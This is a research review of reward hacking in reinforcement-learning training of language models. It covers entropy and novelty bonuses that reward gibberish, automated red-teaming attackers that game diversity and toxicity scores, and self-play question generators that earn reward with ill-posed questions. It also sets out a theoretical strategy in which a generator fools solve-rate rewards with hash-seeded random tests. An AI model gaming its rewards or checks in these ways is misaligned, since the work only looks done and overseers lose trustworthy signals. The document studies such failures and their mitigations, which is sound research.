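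With the factor at ½, Info-GRPO reached 62.1% on AIME 2024, against 57.9% for GRPO. Averaged over five benchmarks, it gained 2.9 to 4.0 points on three models but only 0.2 on Qwen2.5-7B. Hu and colleagues think that model produces too few valid lines of reasoning to vary. It is unclear how much the seeds contribute. Adding them without the new objective lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 45.0% to 42.2%, and nobody has run the method with the same seed every time. Some of the gain may come from making half of the answers more certain.

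### Entropy as a weight on updates

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, use entropy in a way that gives the model no direct incentive to raise it. After GRPO has calculated a token's advantage A, they add

min(αH, |A|/2)

where H is the entropy at that token's position and α is 0.4. They detach H, which means that training treats it as a fixed number and doesn't differentiate it. The clipping at |A|/2 ensures that the addition can never turn a penalty into a reward. A token in a correct answer gets up to one and a half times its usual credit if the model was uncertain there, and a token in a wrong answer gets as little as half its usual penalty.

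This prevents several kinds of gaming. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, A is zero and so is the addition. A token also gets no credit for leading to uncertain positions later in the answer, so the model can't gain by steering towards them.

The term doesn't preserve entropy, however. Extra credit for a token makes it more probable, which usually reduces the uncertainty that earned the credit. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, entropy after 2,000 steps was 0.17 nats with the term and 0.34 without it. A run with an ordinary entropy bonus had a sudden spike in entropy after step 1,500. Jin and colleagues also found that the term slightly deepened the entropy collapse. The average mathematics score still rose from 45.0% to 45.5%, so the gain didn't come from a more random policy.

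### Explosion without a bonus

Entropy can also rise sharply without an entropy bonus. GRPO limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability, usually to about 20% in either direction. A common modification called Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 28%, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens grow faster. With that change alone, Jin and colleagues' model finished with an entropy of 0.54 nats, above its starting level, instead of 0.018.

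In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-8B-Base with Clip-Higher and no entropy bonus. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, then stayed high and unstable after step 100 while accuracy levelled off. They traced most of the rise to answers with negative advantages. If one answer in 16 is correct, each of the 15 wrong ones gets an advantage of −0.26. These many small penalties fall mostly on likely tokens, flattening the distribution, the reverse of entropy collapse.

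Their remedy uses a quantile of the group's rewards as the baseline instead of the mean. For right-or-wrong rewards, this baseline is either 0 or 1. With their default setting, if at most 60% of the answers are correct, the baseline is 0, so training reinforces the correct answers and the wrong ones have no effect. If more than 60% are correct, the baseline is 1, and training only penalises the wrong answers. About 80% of answers then had an advantage of zero. Entropy stabilised, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 39.7% to 48.2%, although pass@16 barely changed.

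This is good evidence that an entropy bonus isn't the only cause of rising entropy, but the explosion Wu and colleagues reported was much milder than the one at step 40. Their model still solved two in five AIME problems on the first attempt. The words at its uncertain positions even became less varied, shifting from "wait" and "perhaps" towards "so" and "let". Ordinary training made the policy more uncertain than was useful, but there is no sign that its output was becoming random.

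### The effect of small bonuses

A plain entropy bonus with a modest weight usually does little harm. The table gives average percent accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, except for the last row, which gives accuracy on AIME 2024 alone.

| Experiment | No bonus | Plain bonus | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 (SIREN) |
| Shen, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 (AEnt) |
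| Shen, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 (AEnt) |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 33.4 | 34.3 | 35.2 (detached term) |
| Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.9 | 53.2 | 62.1 (Info-GRPO) |

The plain entropy bonus helped slightly in four of the five rows, even in Cheng and colleagues' run with the late spike. The alternatives did better in every row, but each was tested in the paper that proposed it.

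Test settings may hide some of the damage. All the experiments in the table sampled test answers at a temperature of 0.6, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. At that temperature, the 1% leak from the earlier example shrinks to about one stray token in six million, so a 4,000-token answer would almost always contain none. Jin and colleagues tested at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Their adaptive bonus gained 0.4 points on mathematics but roughly halved the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 12.4% to 6.3%. Stray tokens might account for part of that drop, since one wrong symbol can break a program, but the training data contained only mathematics, so other explanations are possible.

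### Gaming or a badly chosen objective

The entropy explosion at step 40 meets the usual definition of reward hacking. The designers rewarded entropy to get the model to try different solutions, but the model produced high-entropy output that contained no solutions.

Entropy explosion under a bonus is better described as the result of a badly specified objective than as gaming, which implies that the policy found a loophole. The boat in the racing game found a circuit that its designers had not anticipated, whereas the entropy formula plainly has its maximum at the uniform distribution. When the bonus outweighs the reward for correct answers, as in the 4,000-token example with β = 0.005, a policy that produces noise is optimizing the objective as written. The same bonus does less harm in a video game because even random moves are legal there. The term "gaming" fits the explosion reported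 by Wu and colleagues even less well, because their objective did not reward entropy.

A filter for gibberish would leave the reward for more entropy in place, and the model could earn it with any randomness that passed the filter. Anchoring entropy to a chosen level removes the reward for exceeding that level, but it still doesn't distinguish variety of method from variety of wording.

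## Rewards for surprising or novel text

An entropy bonus on each token is the same whether the finished answer is right or wrong. Some researchers instead score the novelty of the whole finished answer, so that training can treat an unusual correct answer differently from an unusual wrong one. However, each of the usual measures of novelty gives high scores to some kind of junk text.

### Surprise

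Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for answers that were improbable under its own policy. For an answer of T tokens, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(token)

where π is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. B is the average surprise per token, and its exponential is a standard measure called perplexity. An answer made of near-certain tokens has a B close to zero, while one whose tokens each had a probability of one in ten has a B of 2.3 nats.

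Averaged over many samples, the perplexity bonus B is roughly the same as the policy's entropy. Unlike an entropy term in the objective, B is computed for one sampled answer and can reinforce only what that answer contains. The entropy at a given position is the same whichever token the model picks, but B is lower if the model confidently picks a wrong token than if it picks an unlikely one.

Dai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified training step, correct answers gain more probability when they are surprising, and wrong answers lose more when the model is confident in them. They saw a related effect in their experiments. Under plain GRPO, correct answers started with lower perplexity than wrong ones, but the gap shrank during training until the model was equally confident in both. With the bonus, the gap lasted throughout training.

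They also warn that a model could raise B by writing poor or inaccurate answers with high perplexity. A few stray tokens would be enough. If a 500-token solution averages 0.1 nats per token, adding thirteen tokens with a surprise of 10 nats each raises the average to 0.35, and a grader that checks only the final answer would miss them. The extra bonus would disappear if the model always added the same thirteen tokens, because they would become predictable, but tokens drawn at random would stay surprising.

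The remedy is a cap:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the checker's reward, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and ω is a weight that changes during training. With the published settings, κ = 3 and α = 1, the bonus stops growing once B reaches 0.33 nats per token. A page of random tokens therefore gets no larger a bonus than a slightly unusual solution. If ω is 1, correct answers score between 1 and 1.33 and wrong ones between −1 and −0.67, so the bonus cannot make a wrong answer's reward positive.

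### Group normalisation and the cap

However, GRPO's normalisation can undo the cap because it compares each reward with the rest of its group, regardless of whether the reward is positive. In the following invented example, all four answers to a question are wrong.

| Bonus | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.95 | −1.34 |
| 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| 0.15 | −0.85 | +0.45 |
| 0.20 | −0.80 | +1.34 |

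Training will make the two most surprising wrong answers more probable, even though every bonus is well below the cap and every reward is negative. As with β earlier, a smaller ω would leave the advantages unchanged. A single correct answer would restore the intended order. If the fourth answer were right and scored 1.20, its advantage would be +1.73, and the other three would have advantages of −0.63, −0.58 and −0.52.

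*CDE*'s published design does not seem to avoid this. Wrong answers score −1, so |r|/κ is 1/3 and they qualify for a bonus. The bonus is added to the reward before normalisation, and Dai and colleagues describe no safeguard for groups without a correct answer. Such groups are common on hard questions. Dai and colleagues sampled eight answers per question, so if a model solves a question one time in twenty, about two groups in three will contain no correct answer.

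Scoring wrong answers 0 instead of −1 would solve the problem, because their cap would be zero. But it would also remove the extra penalty for confident mistakes, which is half of what the theorem guarantees.

The bonus can't distinguish a new approach from the usual mistake in odd wording, but there is a case for leaving the design as it is. Plain GRPO gets no training signal from a group of wrong answers, and making the less likely ones more likely is a form of exploration. The cap also limits this effect, because once every answer in a group averages more than 0.33 nats per token, they all receive the same bonus and their advantages are zero.

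The measured gains are modest. Dai and colleagues, who presented the method at ICLR in 2026, reported an improvement of about 3 points on AIME. In the 2025 results for the perplexity bonus, Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 20.8% to 23.3% on AIME 2024 and from 21.0% to 23.5% on AIME 2025, less than one extra problem on each exam. Its average over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 50.6%.

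That gain depended entirely on phasing the bonus out. With a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2% and entropy kept fluctuating. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly, while gentler linear and cosine schedules reached 48.7% and 49.7%. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the usual need to move from exploring to exploiting. The same pattern would also be expected if a lasting bonus kept reinforcing surprising mistakes, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

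### Disagreement about the reward

*CDE* includes a second bonus, for an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a critic, a network that reads the answer so far and predicts the final reward. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output heads, and in the versions with eight or sixteen heads they trained each head on a different random half of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions, a form of ensemble disagreement. It takes little extra compute because the heads share a single language model.

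Gibberish should be a poor long-term source of this bonus. The heads may disagree about a strange text at first, but they predict its reward, not its wording. Once they have been trained on enough random text that fails, they will all predict failure, however unpredictable the next random token is. The main risk is that the heads agree on a mistake and a good idea gets no bonus. Any small ensemble has this risk, but the shared network makes it worse here.

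The experiments fit this account. The average disagreement fell steadily during training and was lower on the training questions than on two sets of questions the critic had not trained on. Dai and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear setting, the bonus converges to a classical count-based one. Unlike the perplexity bonus, the disagreement bonus worked without a schedule to phase it out. Average accuracy rose from 46.5% with ordinary PPO to 48.5% with four heads and 48.6% with sixteen, although two heads made almost no difference.

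Its cap is also in a better place. The method adds

ω × min(|A|/κ, αB)

to the advantage A itself, where B is now the disagreement. With κ = 3 and ω no greater than 1, a negative advantage keeps at least two thirds of its size, and no group normalisation follows that could reverse it.

### Counting what the model has written

Before settling on these bonuses, Dai and colleagues tried counting answers directly. Long answers are almost never identical, so the researchers had to group similar ones. For each answer, they took a vector of the model's internal activations, multiplied it by a random matrix and kept only the signs of the results. This procedure, SimHash, gives similar vectors the same string of signs. An answer whose string had occurred n times got a bonus proportional to 1/√n.

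It failed because most answers fell into the same few groups or neighbouring ones. The activations identified a text as a mathematical solution but hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another, so a bonus like this gives little reward for trying a different method. The easiest way to reach an empty group would presumably be to write something that did not look like a solution.

Zhang and colleagues' coin-flip network makes finer distinctions because it estimates a count at every token. It gave its highest scores to new lines of reasoning and specialised mathematical terms, as intended, but also to Python code followed by supposed output. The model had no tool for running code, so the code was never run and the model made up the output.

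Zhang and colleagues therefore filter the scores before adding them up. They keep only the top 30% of tokens in each answer, and only where those tokens form continuous passages. They then discard passages of pointless repetition, needless code or rare characters that the model produced merely to collect the bonus. Without this last filter, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 38.9%, lower than the 40.5% of plain GRPO. With all the filters it was 42.2%. This is some of the clearest evidence that junk can cancel the whole benefit of a novelty bonus. However, the designer has to know in advance what junk looks like. Code that is noise in a mathematics answer may be necessary in a programming answer, and Zhang and colleagues say that the filter has to vary with the task.

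They also avoid the normalisation problem. They compute the ordinary GRPO advantage A first, add the exploration term E afterwards, and then apply the cap:

new advantage = min(A + γE, 1.5A) if A is positive or zero

new advantage = min(A + γE, 0.5A) if A is negative

A correct answer's credit can grow by at most half, and a wrong answer keeps at least half of its penalty. If every answer in the group is wrong, A and the cap are both zero, so novelty adds no reward. The model therefore gets no help with questions it has never solved, where exploration would be most useful. The method may still help indirectly if habits learned on questions the model sometimes solves carry over to unsolved ones.

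The results suggest that models can still improve under the restriction. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 11.2% to 13.4%, and the share of its problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 50% to 60%, a gain of three problems. In a separate experiment on writing database queries, accuracy on a test set unlike the training data rose from 74.7% to 78.0%.

### Other measures of novelty

Researchers have applied other exploration bonuses to language models. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Sun, Chai and colleagues, adds a reward for novel states to training on human preferences, because that training tends to make a model's outputs less varied. Dai and colleagues mention a method modelled on random network distillation, but object that it needs an extra network and depends on how well a vector can represent a long chain of reasoning.

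An outcome-based bonus depends only on how often the model has given that final answer to the question. Random text in the middle of a solution therefore earns nothing, but the model can still collect the bonus by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a policy could name up to a thousand different answers to one problem without doing any mathematics. A representation-based bonus compares internal activations, as the hashing scheme did, and rewards answers whose activations are far from those of the others.

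The next table shows what counts as new under each bonus. Zhang and colleagues observed the junk listed for token counts, and the other entries in the last column follow from how the bonuses work.

| Bonus | What counts as new | Junk that would score highly |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Text that the policy thought improbable | Random tokens, odd wording |
| Critic disagreement | Text whose reward the heads predict differently | Strange text, until the heads learn that it fails |
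| Token counts | Passages unlike earlier ones | Rare characters, needless code |
| Random network distillation | Text on which the predictor has had little practice | A fresh random string each time |
| Outcome-based | A final answer rarely given to this question | Arbitrary guesses |
| Representation-based | Activations far from those of other answers | A switch of language, format or subject |

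Training can also encourage variety without measuring novelty. Takashiro and colleagues train directly for the best result among K attempts. Their method credits each answer with the amount by which its reward exceeds the best of K − 1 others, averaged over all the ways of choosing those others from the group, and then subtracts a baseline. In a group of 16 with K = 4, if 4 answers are correct, each correct one gets a credit of 0.48 before the baseline is subtracted, because that is the chance that three others chosen at random are all wrong. If 12 are correct, the credit is only 0.009.

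Training therefore concentrates on questions the model seldom solves rather than those it already solves. A wrong answer never scores higher than the other answers, so gibberish and novel mistakes earn nothing. The method did better than plain GRPO and an entropy-based method on five mathematics benchmarks. However, like the cap of Zhang and colleagues, it gives no signal when every answer is wrong.

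### Novelty in automated red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave, so developers can fix the problem. To automate this, researchers train one language model, the attacker, to write test prompts for another, the target. A classifier grades the target's replies, and the grade is the attacker's reward. With no other reward, an attacker usually finds a few prompts that work and repeats them with small variations. Such a test finds few of the target's other weaknesses, so researchers add a reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones. Whether this improves the test depends on how well they measure the difference.

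In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) rewarded prompts for having low similarity to earlier prompts on two measures, and added a small entropy bonus. One measure counts the short word sequences that a prompt shares with earlier prompts. The other compares their sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to represent a sentence's meaning.

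A string of random letters shares no words with other text, so it counts as completely novel on the first measure. In their experiments with instructions, Hong and colleagues therefore subtracted a gibberish penalty, equal to the probability a public classifier assigned to the prompt being gibberish. The attackers easily learned to avoid the penalty, and most of their prompts passed the classifier. However, the classifier checks whether text looks like natural language, so a fluent sentence can pass without making sense.

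They also found that randomness was a poor substitute for novelty. The entropy bonus alone improved the embedding measure slightly and the word-sequence measure not at all. They used a weight of 0.01. Smaller and somewhat larger weights gave similar results, but at 1.0 the share of prompts that drew a toxic reply fell considerably. The entropy bonus doesn't take earlier prompts into account, so a policy can be quite random and still keep producing similar prompts, whereas the two novelty measures compare each prompt with everything the attacker has written before.

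The toxicity classifier that grades replies can also be wrong. One of the successes that Hong and colleagues list against a safety-trained model is a polite explanation that a language model can't become a doctor, which the classifier scored at 94%. An attacker rewarded for such a reply has found a weakness in the classifier, not in the target model. Novelty rewards could make these errors more common by pushing the attacker toward unusual exchanges.

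### Padding and multiplied rewards

A team at OpenAI ran into a simpler trick. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, found that an attacker could easily raise its measured diversity by adding arbitrary text to its prompts. The embedding changed, but the test was essentially the same. They responded with a length penalty, and they multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them:

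reward = success × similarity to a given example × diversity × length factor

The example is a sample prompt for the attacker's assigned goal. Because the goals vary, staying close to the examples keeps the prompts varied too. The length factor falls from 1 for short prompts to 0.5 for long ones.

Multiplying success by diversity, instead of adding them, prevents novel text from earning a reward when it achieves nothing. Suppose an attacker can write either a prompt with a success score of 0.8 and a diversity score of 0.5, or nonsense with a success score of 0 and a diversity score of 1. If the reward is success plus twice the diversity, the nonsense scores 2.0 and the prompt scores 1.8. If the reward is the product, the nonsense scores 0 and the prompt scores 0.4, and no weight on diversity can change the order.

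Multiplying success by diversity does not prevent padding, because a padded prompt may still succeed. If padding raises diversity from 0.3 to 0.5 and success stays at 0.8, the product rises from 0.24 to 0.40. A length factor of 0.5 lowers the padded prompt's reward to 0.20, below the original 0.24. The penalty works only if it lowers the reward by more than the added diversity raises it, and it also discourages prompts that are long for a good reason. Beutel and colleagues accept this because they consider short, simple attacks more valuable to find, as real users are more likely to stumble on them.

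In one task, Beutel and colleagues combined scores by addition, grading success as the average of one score for breaking a general content policy and another for achieving the specific goal. The attackers mostly raised the first and largely ignored the second. Multiplying the scores would have pushed them toward both, but a reward close to zero gives the attacker little to learn from. Beutel and colleagues kept the length factor above 0.5 for that reason.

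They acknowledge that the diversity scores mean little. On their main measure, an attacker trained with the curiosity rewards of Hong and colleagues scored 0.08, four times the score of one trained on success alone, but its prompts looked fairly uniform to a human reader. They then separated style from subject by removing the part of each embedding that described the attack's goal. Attackers did better on whichever measure, style or overall diversity, they had been rewarded for. These results confirm that the training works, but they don't show which attacker tests a model more thoroughly.

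### Outliers and constraints

A novelty measure can also stop working as the record of past prompts grows. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiveR-CT* that when novelty is the average distance from all earlier prompts, one more prompt barely changes the average. If an outlier has nothing in common with 10,000 earlier prompts, its average similarity to the record is still only about 0.01 after the attacker has repeated it 100 times, so it still counts as almost perfectly novel. They instead compare each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours, so the outlier loses all its novelty after 16 repetitions.

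They tested the change by training one version of their attacker on the average over the whole record. That version scored best on average distance, which it was trained on, but worse on the other three diversity measures. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, and it shows why one should judge a novelty reward by a measure the attacker was not trained on.

Zhao and colleagues also turned the gibberish penalty into a constraint. The weight on the penalty rises while the average gibberish score is above a chosen limit and falls while it is below. The attacker gains nothing by making its prompts more fluent than the limit requires, so it is freer to vary them. The benefit was very small. The word-sequence measure rose from 0.81 to 0.83 and the embedding measure from 0.385 to 0.391, and both increases were within the variation between runs. Because the limit applies to the average, an attacker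 can mix a few gibberish prompts with many clean ones and stay within it.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, rebuilt five of these methods on the same code to compare them fairly. They found that earlier evaluations had counted gibberish prompts towards diversity, so an attacker could have seemed more thorough by writing nonsense. Some had also reused novelty scores recorded during training, which are out of date by the end because the record has grown. Their benchmark recalculates novelty at the end and ignores any prompt that fails a gibberish test. On this benchmark, the methods with constraints did better than those without, but none scored above 0.5 on a combined measure of toxicity and diversity. All the experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as both attacker and target.

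The new benchmark also has weaknesses. It measures a prompt's diversity as the negative log of its estimated density among all the prompts, so prompts further from the rest score higher. Only the gibberish test separates useful outliers from useless ones, and it uses the same public classifier that several of the attackers trained against. When Zheng and colleagues used their diversity score as a training reward, the resulting attacker beat the earlier methods by a wide margin on the combined measure, which includes that score.

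## Question generators rewarded for an uncertain solver

In self-play for reasoning, a question generator is rewarded when another model, the solver, is unsure of the answer. The solver then trains on the generator's questions, the generator trains against the improved solver, and in principle the cycle can continue without any questions written by people. Self-play produced superhuman Go and chess programs, but the rules of those games determine who has won, whereas a generator that writes in ordinary language can ask questions that have no answer.

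### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start both roles from the same base model. The generator writes a mathematics question, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the question's label. If p̂ is the share of the ten answers that match the label, the generator earns

reward = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree and 0 when all ten do. After a few training steps, the generator writes 8,000 questions. The solver trains with GRPO on those where between three and seven answers agreed, and it earns 1 whenever its answer matches the label.

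The target is one half because the solver learns most when its answers are evenly split between right and wrong. But that reasoning applies to the probability of a correct answer, and p̂ measures only how often the solver's answers agree with each other.

Suppose the generator writes, "Anna and Ben share 30 sweets in the ratio 2 to 3. How many does the older child get?" The answer is 12 or 18, depending on who is older, but their ages aren't given. If the solver picks each number half the time and answers ten times, the generator's reward averages about 0.75 and reaches its maximum of 1 when the answers split evenly. A sound question that the solver gets right half the time earns roughly the same average, but that reward falls to zero as the solver learns to answer it and its answers agree. The sweets question contains nothing to learn, so the generator can keep earning up to the maximum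 as long as the solver keeps guessing.

R-Zero's solver may stop guessing, because it trains on its own majority answers and could learn to always answer 12. The generator can then leave out a different fact and get the same reward as before. A question so garbled that all ten answers differ gets a reward of only 0.2, whereas an entropy reward would be highest for it.

Three rounds of the method raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.1%, compared with 45.0% after training on questions from an untrained generator. In the fourth round the score fell to 46.5%, and smaller models peaked earlier. It is unclear how much of the gain came from rewarding uncertainty, because without the repetition penalty the score was 45.8%, only 0.8 points higher than with the untrained generator.

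### The fall in label accuracy

Huang and colleagues also checked the labels on a sample of 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as correct. The majority vote matched those answers 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that this is a fundamental problem for models that train themselves.

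Harder questions could explain the fall without any increase in ill-posed ones. The questions did get harder, since the solver from the first round scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third, and a majority vote is more often wrong on hard questions. The measurement also doesn't isolate ill-posed questions, because GPT-4o answered every question. If GPT-4o and the solver both gave the older child 12 sweets, the label would count as correct.

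The figures also depend on the judge. Using Google's Gemini instead of GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues found that label accuracy fell from 71% to 49% over three rounds and to 42% after a fourth. They doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the later decline in performance. Their smallest model started getting worse when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were.

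### Counting the invalid questions

A judge can separate hard questions from unanswerable ones only if it can reject a question. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero and used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to judge whether each of 200 questions per round was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

R-Zero's filter made this worse. In the fifth round, only 27.6% of the questions that passed it were valid. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove ill-posed questions, because very low agreement often indicates ambiguity. The valid share was probably this low because the filter also discards questions on which the solver's answers nearly always agree, and those are mostly sound. A question with two plausible answers falls in the middle of the range the filter keeps.

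Among 1,317 invalid questions from the filtered training sets, the most common fault was self-contradiction, at 29%. Another 27% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% lacked necessary information. The exact shares are uncertain because the judge is a model, and it counted open-ended questions and those it couldn't assess as invalid. Still, the valid share nearly halved in five rounds under the same judge, which is strong evidence that the problem grew.

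Li and colleagues then tested whether the invalid questions harmed training. They took 1,273 training questions, 507 of them invalid, and had GPT-5.6-Sol repair those 507 while changing the difficulty as little as possible. The base model averaged 46.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Training on the original set raised the average to 46.5%, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.9%, so the invalid questions cancelled nearly all the benefit of training. The repairs may also have improved the questions in other ways, since GPT-5.6-Sol was far stronger than the generator.

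Ill-posed questions only partly explain R-Zero's collapse. By the tenth round, the solver was also mislabeling valid questions. Its majority label was correct for just 2% of the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol judged valid, and its benchmark average had fallen to 34.6%.

### A generator that always wins

These results don't require the generator to have a strategy, because training reinforces whatever splits the solver's answers. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) train one model both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them, using program tests to decide whether a repair works. In an appendix, they argue that a sufficiently intelligent generator could earn its best reward while the solver learned nothing useful.

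The solver makes eight attempts at each bug, and s is the share that succeed. A bug that fails the validity checks earns −1. A valid bug earns −0.8 if s is 0 or 1, and otherwise 1 − 1.8s. This seems to favour bugs that the solver almost never fixes, but in eight attempts such a bug usually looks impossible and earns −0.8. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward for a valid bug is

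R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

Wei and colleagues put the best solve rate at around 0.2. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives 0.26. The expected reward is 0.37 at that rate and −0.68 at a solve rate of 0.01.

A generator that could hold the solve rate at 26%, whatever the solver did, would earn the maximum reward. If it writes the tests, it can do this with a test that draws a random number and passes 26% of the time. A designer could catch this by running the test twice on the same code and rejecting it if the results differ.

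The generator can get around that check by computing the "random" number from the text of the solver's code. A hash function turns any text into an arbitrary-looking number that is always the same for that text, so the same repair always gets the same result, while different repairs pass or fail as if at random. If the designer also requires the original program to pass, the generator can add an exception for it. Like the encrypted text discussed earlier, the test is deterministic, but the solver learns nothing about the bug from it. A solver that can run the test might instead learn to game tests by adding blank spaces to its code until the code passes.

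Fixing the tests in advance doesn't solve the problem either. The generator can put the random failure into the program itself and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find it. The solver then does best by changing nothing. Wei and colleagues think this is hard to rule out in theory as long as the generator can write arbitrary programs.

Their other example, the tunnel-vision generator, needs no randomness. It finds one setting that controls difficulty, such as the number of digits in a multiplication, and increases it whenever the solver improves. It can also chain problems together and require the solver to get all of them right. A solver that gets 80% of some kind of problem right will solve a chain of six 26% of the time. When it reaches 90%, it will solve a chain of thirteen almost as often. Every question has a correct answer, and the solver does learn,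 but only about one narrow kind of problem.

Wei and colleagues recommend stopping self-play well before the generator reaches its best strategy, unlike in chess, where more self-play generally produces a stronger player. They suggest basing the generator's problems on large and varied collections of real code or documents, and keeping it close to its original instructions. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued exposure to human language, because two models can communicate successfully in a language that people don't understand.

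### What happened in training

Wei and colleagues make a theoretical argument in the appendix and do not report observing this behaviour. They add that even a superintelligent generator might not find these strategies if it were unaware of its situation. In their experiments, the problem was that a generator told only to introduce bugs made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Instructions to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past changes produced more useful bugs. The solver improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems.

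The solve-rate reward contributed very little to this, since a generator rewarded only for passing the validity checks did almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that the generator can't learn enough about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. If so, the reward also put little pressure on the generator to game it, so the absence of random tests in these runs is weak evidence about what stronger optimisation would produce.

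R-Zero's training questions became concentrated in a few types. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by mathematical task, and the five largest groups grew from 17% of the training questions in the first round to 69% in the fifth. The repetition penalty compares wording, so it did not detect this. In one sample, it split the most common type of question into 22 clusters, so each version received only a small penalty.

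### Several solvers

R-Zero's reward comes from a single solver, whose answers may agree because it is consistently wrong. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) therefore adds a reward for disagreement among three solvers. Two are the same Qwen model sampled at different temperatures, and the third is a small Llama model. Each solver generates ten answers, and the most common one counts as its answer. The disagreement score is the entropy of the three solvers' answers divided by log 3, so it is 0 if all three agree, 0.58 if one differs and 1 if all differ. This score has half the weight of the uncertainty reward.

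The resulting solver averaged 45.7% on three sets of competition problems, 1.34 points above R-Zero's 44.4%. On the easier GSM8K, it scored 0.60 points lower than R-Zero. The baseline was R-Zero after one round, and the new method added another round of generator training, which may explain some of the gain.

A second solver helps when the first has a blind spot of its own, but it doesn't help with the sweets question. If Qwen usually assumes that Anna is older and Llama assumes that Ben is, they will disagree even when both are confident. Over eight batches of generator training, the average disagreement score rose from 0.61 to 0.72. If all three solvers responded each time, at least a third of the questions in the last batch must have produced three different answers. The rise could mean that the generator was writing harder questions or worse ones, and Selvendran and Zhang did not check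 whether the questions were well-posed.

### Rejecting bad questions

Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, lets the solver reject a question. Before self-play, they train the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed, using 1,943 questions labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. During self-play, the solver first judges each new question nine times. If more than half of the responses are "INVALID", the generator earns a negative reward of ½ − u, where u is the share of "INVALID" responses. Otherwise, it earns the usual kind of uncertainty reward, provided the question also passes a novelty check.

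The novelty check uses a frozen copy of the base model to compare each question with eight others from the batch, and rejects the question if any of them sets the same task. A question passes about 43% of the time if its type makes up 10% of the batch, but only 6% if its type makes up 30%. Doubling the number of comparisons reduced repetition further but lowered the solver's scores, perhaps because it also blocked harder versions of familiar problems.

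With both checks, at least 94.5% of the generator's questions were valid in every round from the fourth to the tenth. In the tenth round, the solver scored 51.9% on the mathematics benchmarks, 17 points above R-Zero. The solver eventually collapsed without the validity check but declined only mildly without the novelty check. These results are the best evidence so far that judging the questions can keep self-play going, although the method depends on labels from a stronger model. That model was also used to measure the share of valid questions, so the benchmark scores are more convincing.

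On 297 held-out questions in the tenth round, the solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but the reported figures imply that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. A generator trained against this solver may avoid valid questions that resemble invalid ones.

Another check, which takes less compute, compares the two most common answers. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps a question only if the most common of the solver's twelve answers has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the second. A six-to-three split passes but a six-to-five split fails, so the filter removes questions with two equally popular answers. Without this filter or the paper's other addition, a memory of the solver's past errors, label accuracy fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds, measured against answers that people had verified. On the same fifth-round questions, the memory raised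 accuracy to 72%, and the filter raised it to 75%. The filter can still keep a question when most of the solver's answers share the same error.

### Checkable answers

Another approach restricts the generator to questions that a program can settle. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes coding tasks and solves them, and running the code determines the answer, so the solver can no longer make an answer correct by repeating it. When *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tried a reward that peaks at a 50% solve rate in this setting, final validation accuracy fell by 2%. The paper concludes that R-Zero's gains came from other parts of the system, which fits the weak effect of solve-rate feedback on the bug generator.

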